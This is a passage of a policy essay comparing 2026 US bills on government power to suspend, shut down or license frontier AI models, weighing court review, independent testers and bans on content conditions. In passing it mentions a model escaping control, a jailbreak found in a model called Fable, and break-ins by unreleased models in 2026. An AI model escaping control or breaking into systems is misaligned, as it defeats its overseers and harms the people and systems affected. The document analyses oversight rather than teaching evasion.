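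Written reasons would make it harder for officials to change their story, as they did over Fable. But a full explanation of why a model is dangerous could teach people how to misuse it. The developer and the judge should therefore get the complete version, and the public should get an edited one with a note on what kind of material was removed and why.

Court review takes time. Most judges don't know how to assess a test of hacking ability and may simply trust officials who cite national security. In an emergency, the delay can be short, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and keep it in force for up to 14 days. Requiring the government to go to a judge first would therefore reduce safety less than it seems to, provided officials had evidence ready.

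Independent testers would make it harder for officials to invent dangers or for developers to hide them. But each additional tester needs access to a powerful model, sometimes without its safeguards, and may leak information. A private tester that depends on developers for its fees may also be reluctant to fail their models.

A ban on content conditions would stop a regulator from demanding particular answers about politics, history or officials. The ban can't cover all content, because a licence may need to restrict dangerous material such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The law would instead have to forbid any condition unrelated to the dangers it lists. This would leave some risks outside the licence, such as a model that is very good at manipulating voters, because a regulator could hardly test for that without judging political speech.

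The people who test AI models should not answer to politicians who might benefit from the results. They could publish their findings without the minister's approval, and the minister could block a model only if the testers had found a listed danger. However, testers could miss intelligence that only senior officials have, and voters would find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. In the United States, the testers' independence may also be fragile, because the Supreme Court has in recent years widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

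### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Congress considered several ways to give the government power over dangerous models in 2026. The most detailed public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

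The July bill would not have required a licence to release a model. Large developers would have had to file an annual disclosure statement, as in New York, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without one. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would have had to report at least every six months and cover models that the company used only internally. It would have had 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk it found.

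The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model in stages:

1. A provisional order could take effect at once. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time.
2. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to share the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.
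3. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most.
4. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with new findings based on the current facts.

These steps follow *Freedman* in part. But courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before any judicial review. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days and would have ended before any ordinary review. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but the exception might not help a developer that accepted the law and claimed that one order punished it for its views. When the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to customs seizures of obscene material in 1971, it gave the government 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. Under the FRONTIER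 Act, the developer would have to start the case.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The danger must come from a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. This definition is narrow enough to exclude most political uses. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable would probably not have met it, since weaker models could find the same software flaws.

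The secretary would still have considerable freedom. He or she would need a technical assessment only if the Commerce Department had published its methods, and would not need one for a provisional order. The secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision and could overrule the department's AI security chief. The July text does not expressly forbid a condition on a model's political answers.

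The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have sued over any other attempt. That would have discouraged another letter like the one of June 2026. But that letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and an administration could still have given that reason and argued that this limit did not apply.

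### The other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow those systems or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

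The duty to build a shutdown switch raises few speech concerns, because it only ensures that a shutdown order would work. The power to order its use is riskier if CISA defines the triggers loosely. Administrative law would normally let a developer challenge an order in court, but perhaps only after the model had gone offline.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they had taken reasonable steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the government could also block some unsafe models, and that developers could challenge those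 decisions in federal court. The senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Of the five proposals, this one follows *Freedman* most closely. It also suits Anthropic after its experience in June. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would not need a licence.

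OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government the least power. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without waiting. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded.

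A government that cannot refuse a license has little opportunity to censor, but it would have to rely on publicity to get a model changed. Publicity might work when the finding is alarming, because few companies would want to release a model that CAISI had publicly described as useful for making a pathogen. A developer losing to its competitors might release it anyway, though, and the power to refuse a license would matter most in that case.

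| | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's leaked bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a model | Suspend or restrict it | Slow it or shut it down | Block its release | Ask a court to block it | Test it and recommend changes |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined in the bill | Emergencies such as loss of control; CISA sets details | Model judged unsafe | Imminent catastrophic risk | None, as it cannot block |
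| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Deadline for testing, to be set by law |
| Written reasons | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Developer publishes findings |
| Court's role | Reviews final orders | Not reported | Hears challenges | Decides before any block | None |
| Testers | Licensed private verifiers | Not reported | Disputed | Evaluators without a licence | CAISI and certified private assessors |
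| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Unsettled | Judge | Developer |
| Overrides state AI laws | Yes, on frontier risks | Not reported | Yes | Some | Yes, on frontier risks |

The last row matters because a state law can protect people if a federal regulator does nothing. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the July bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. In a September letter, the group and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

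### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the five proposals had become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so it would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

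Two stronger proposals had also appeared. One was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it illegal to release an advanced model without approval, which is a licence in the full sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Courts would have to decide whether *Freedman* applies to AI models, which the other proposals might let them avoid.

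The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had released an outline in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved. These powers would cover far more of the danger than a check at release, including break-ins like those by unreleased models in 2026. But evaluators who work inside a company every day would also have many chances to pass on informal requests, so this draft needs a ban on content conditions more than the others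 do.

Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Any bill Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
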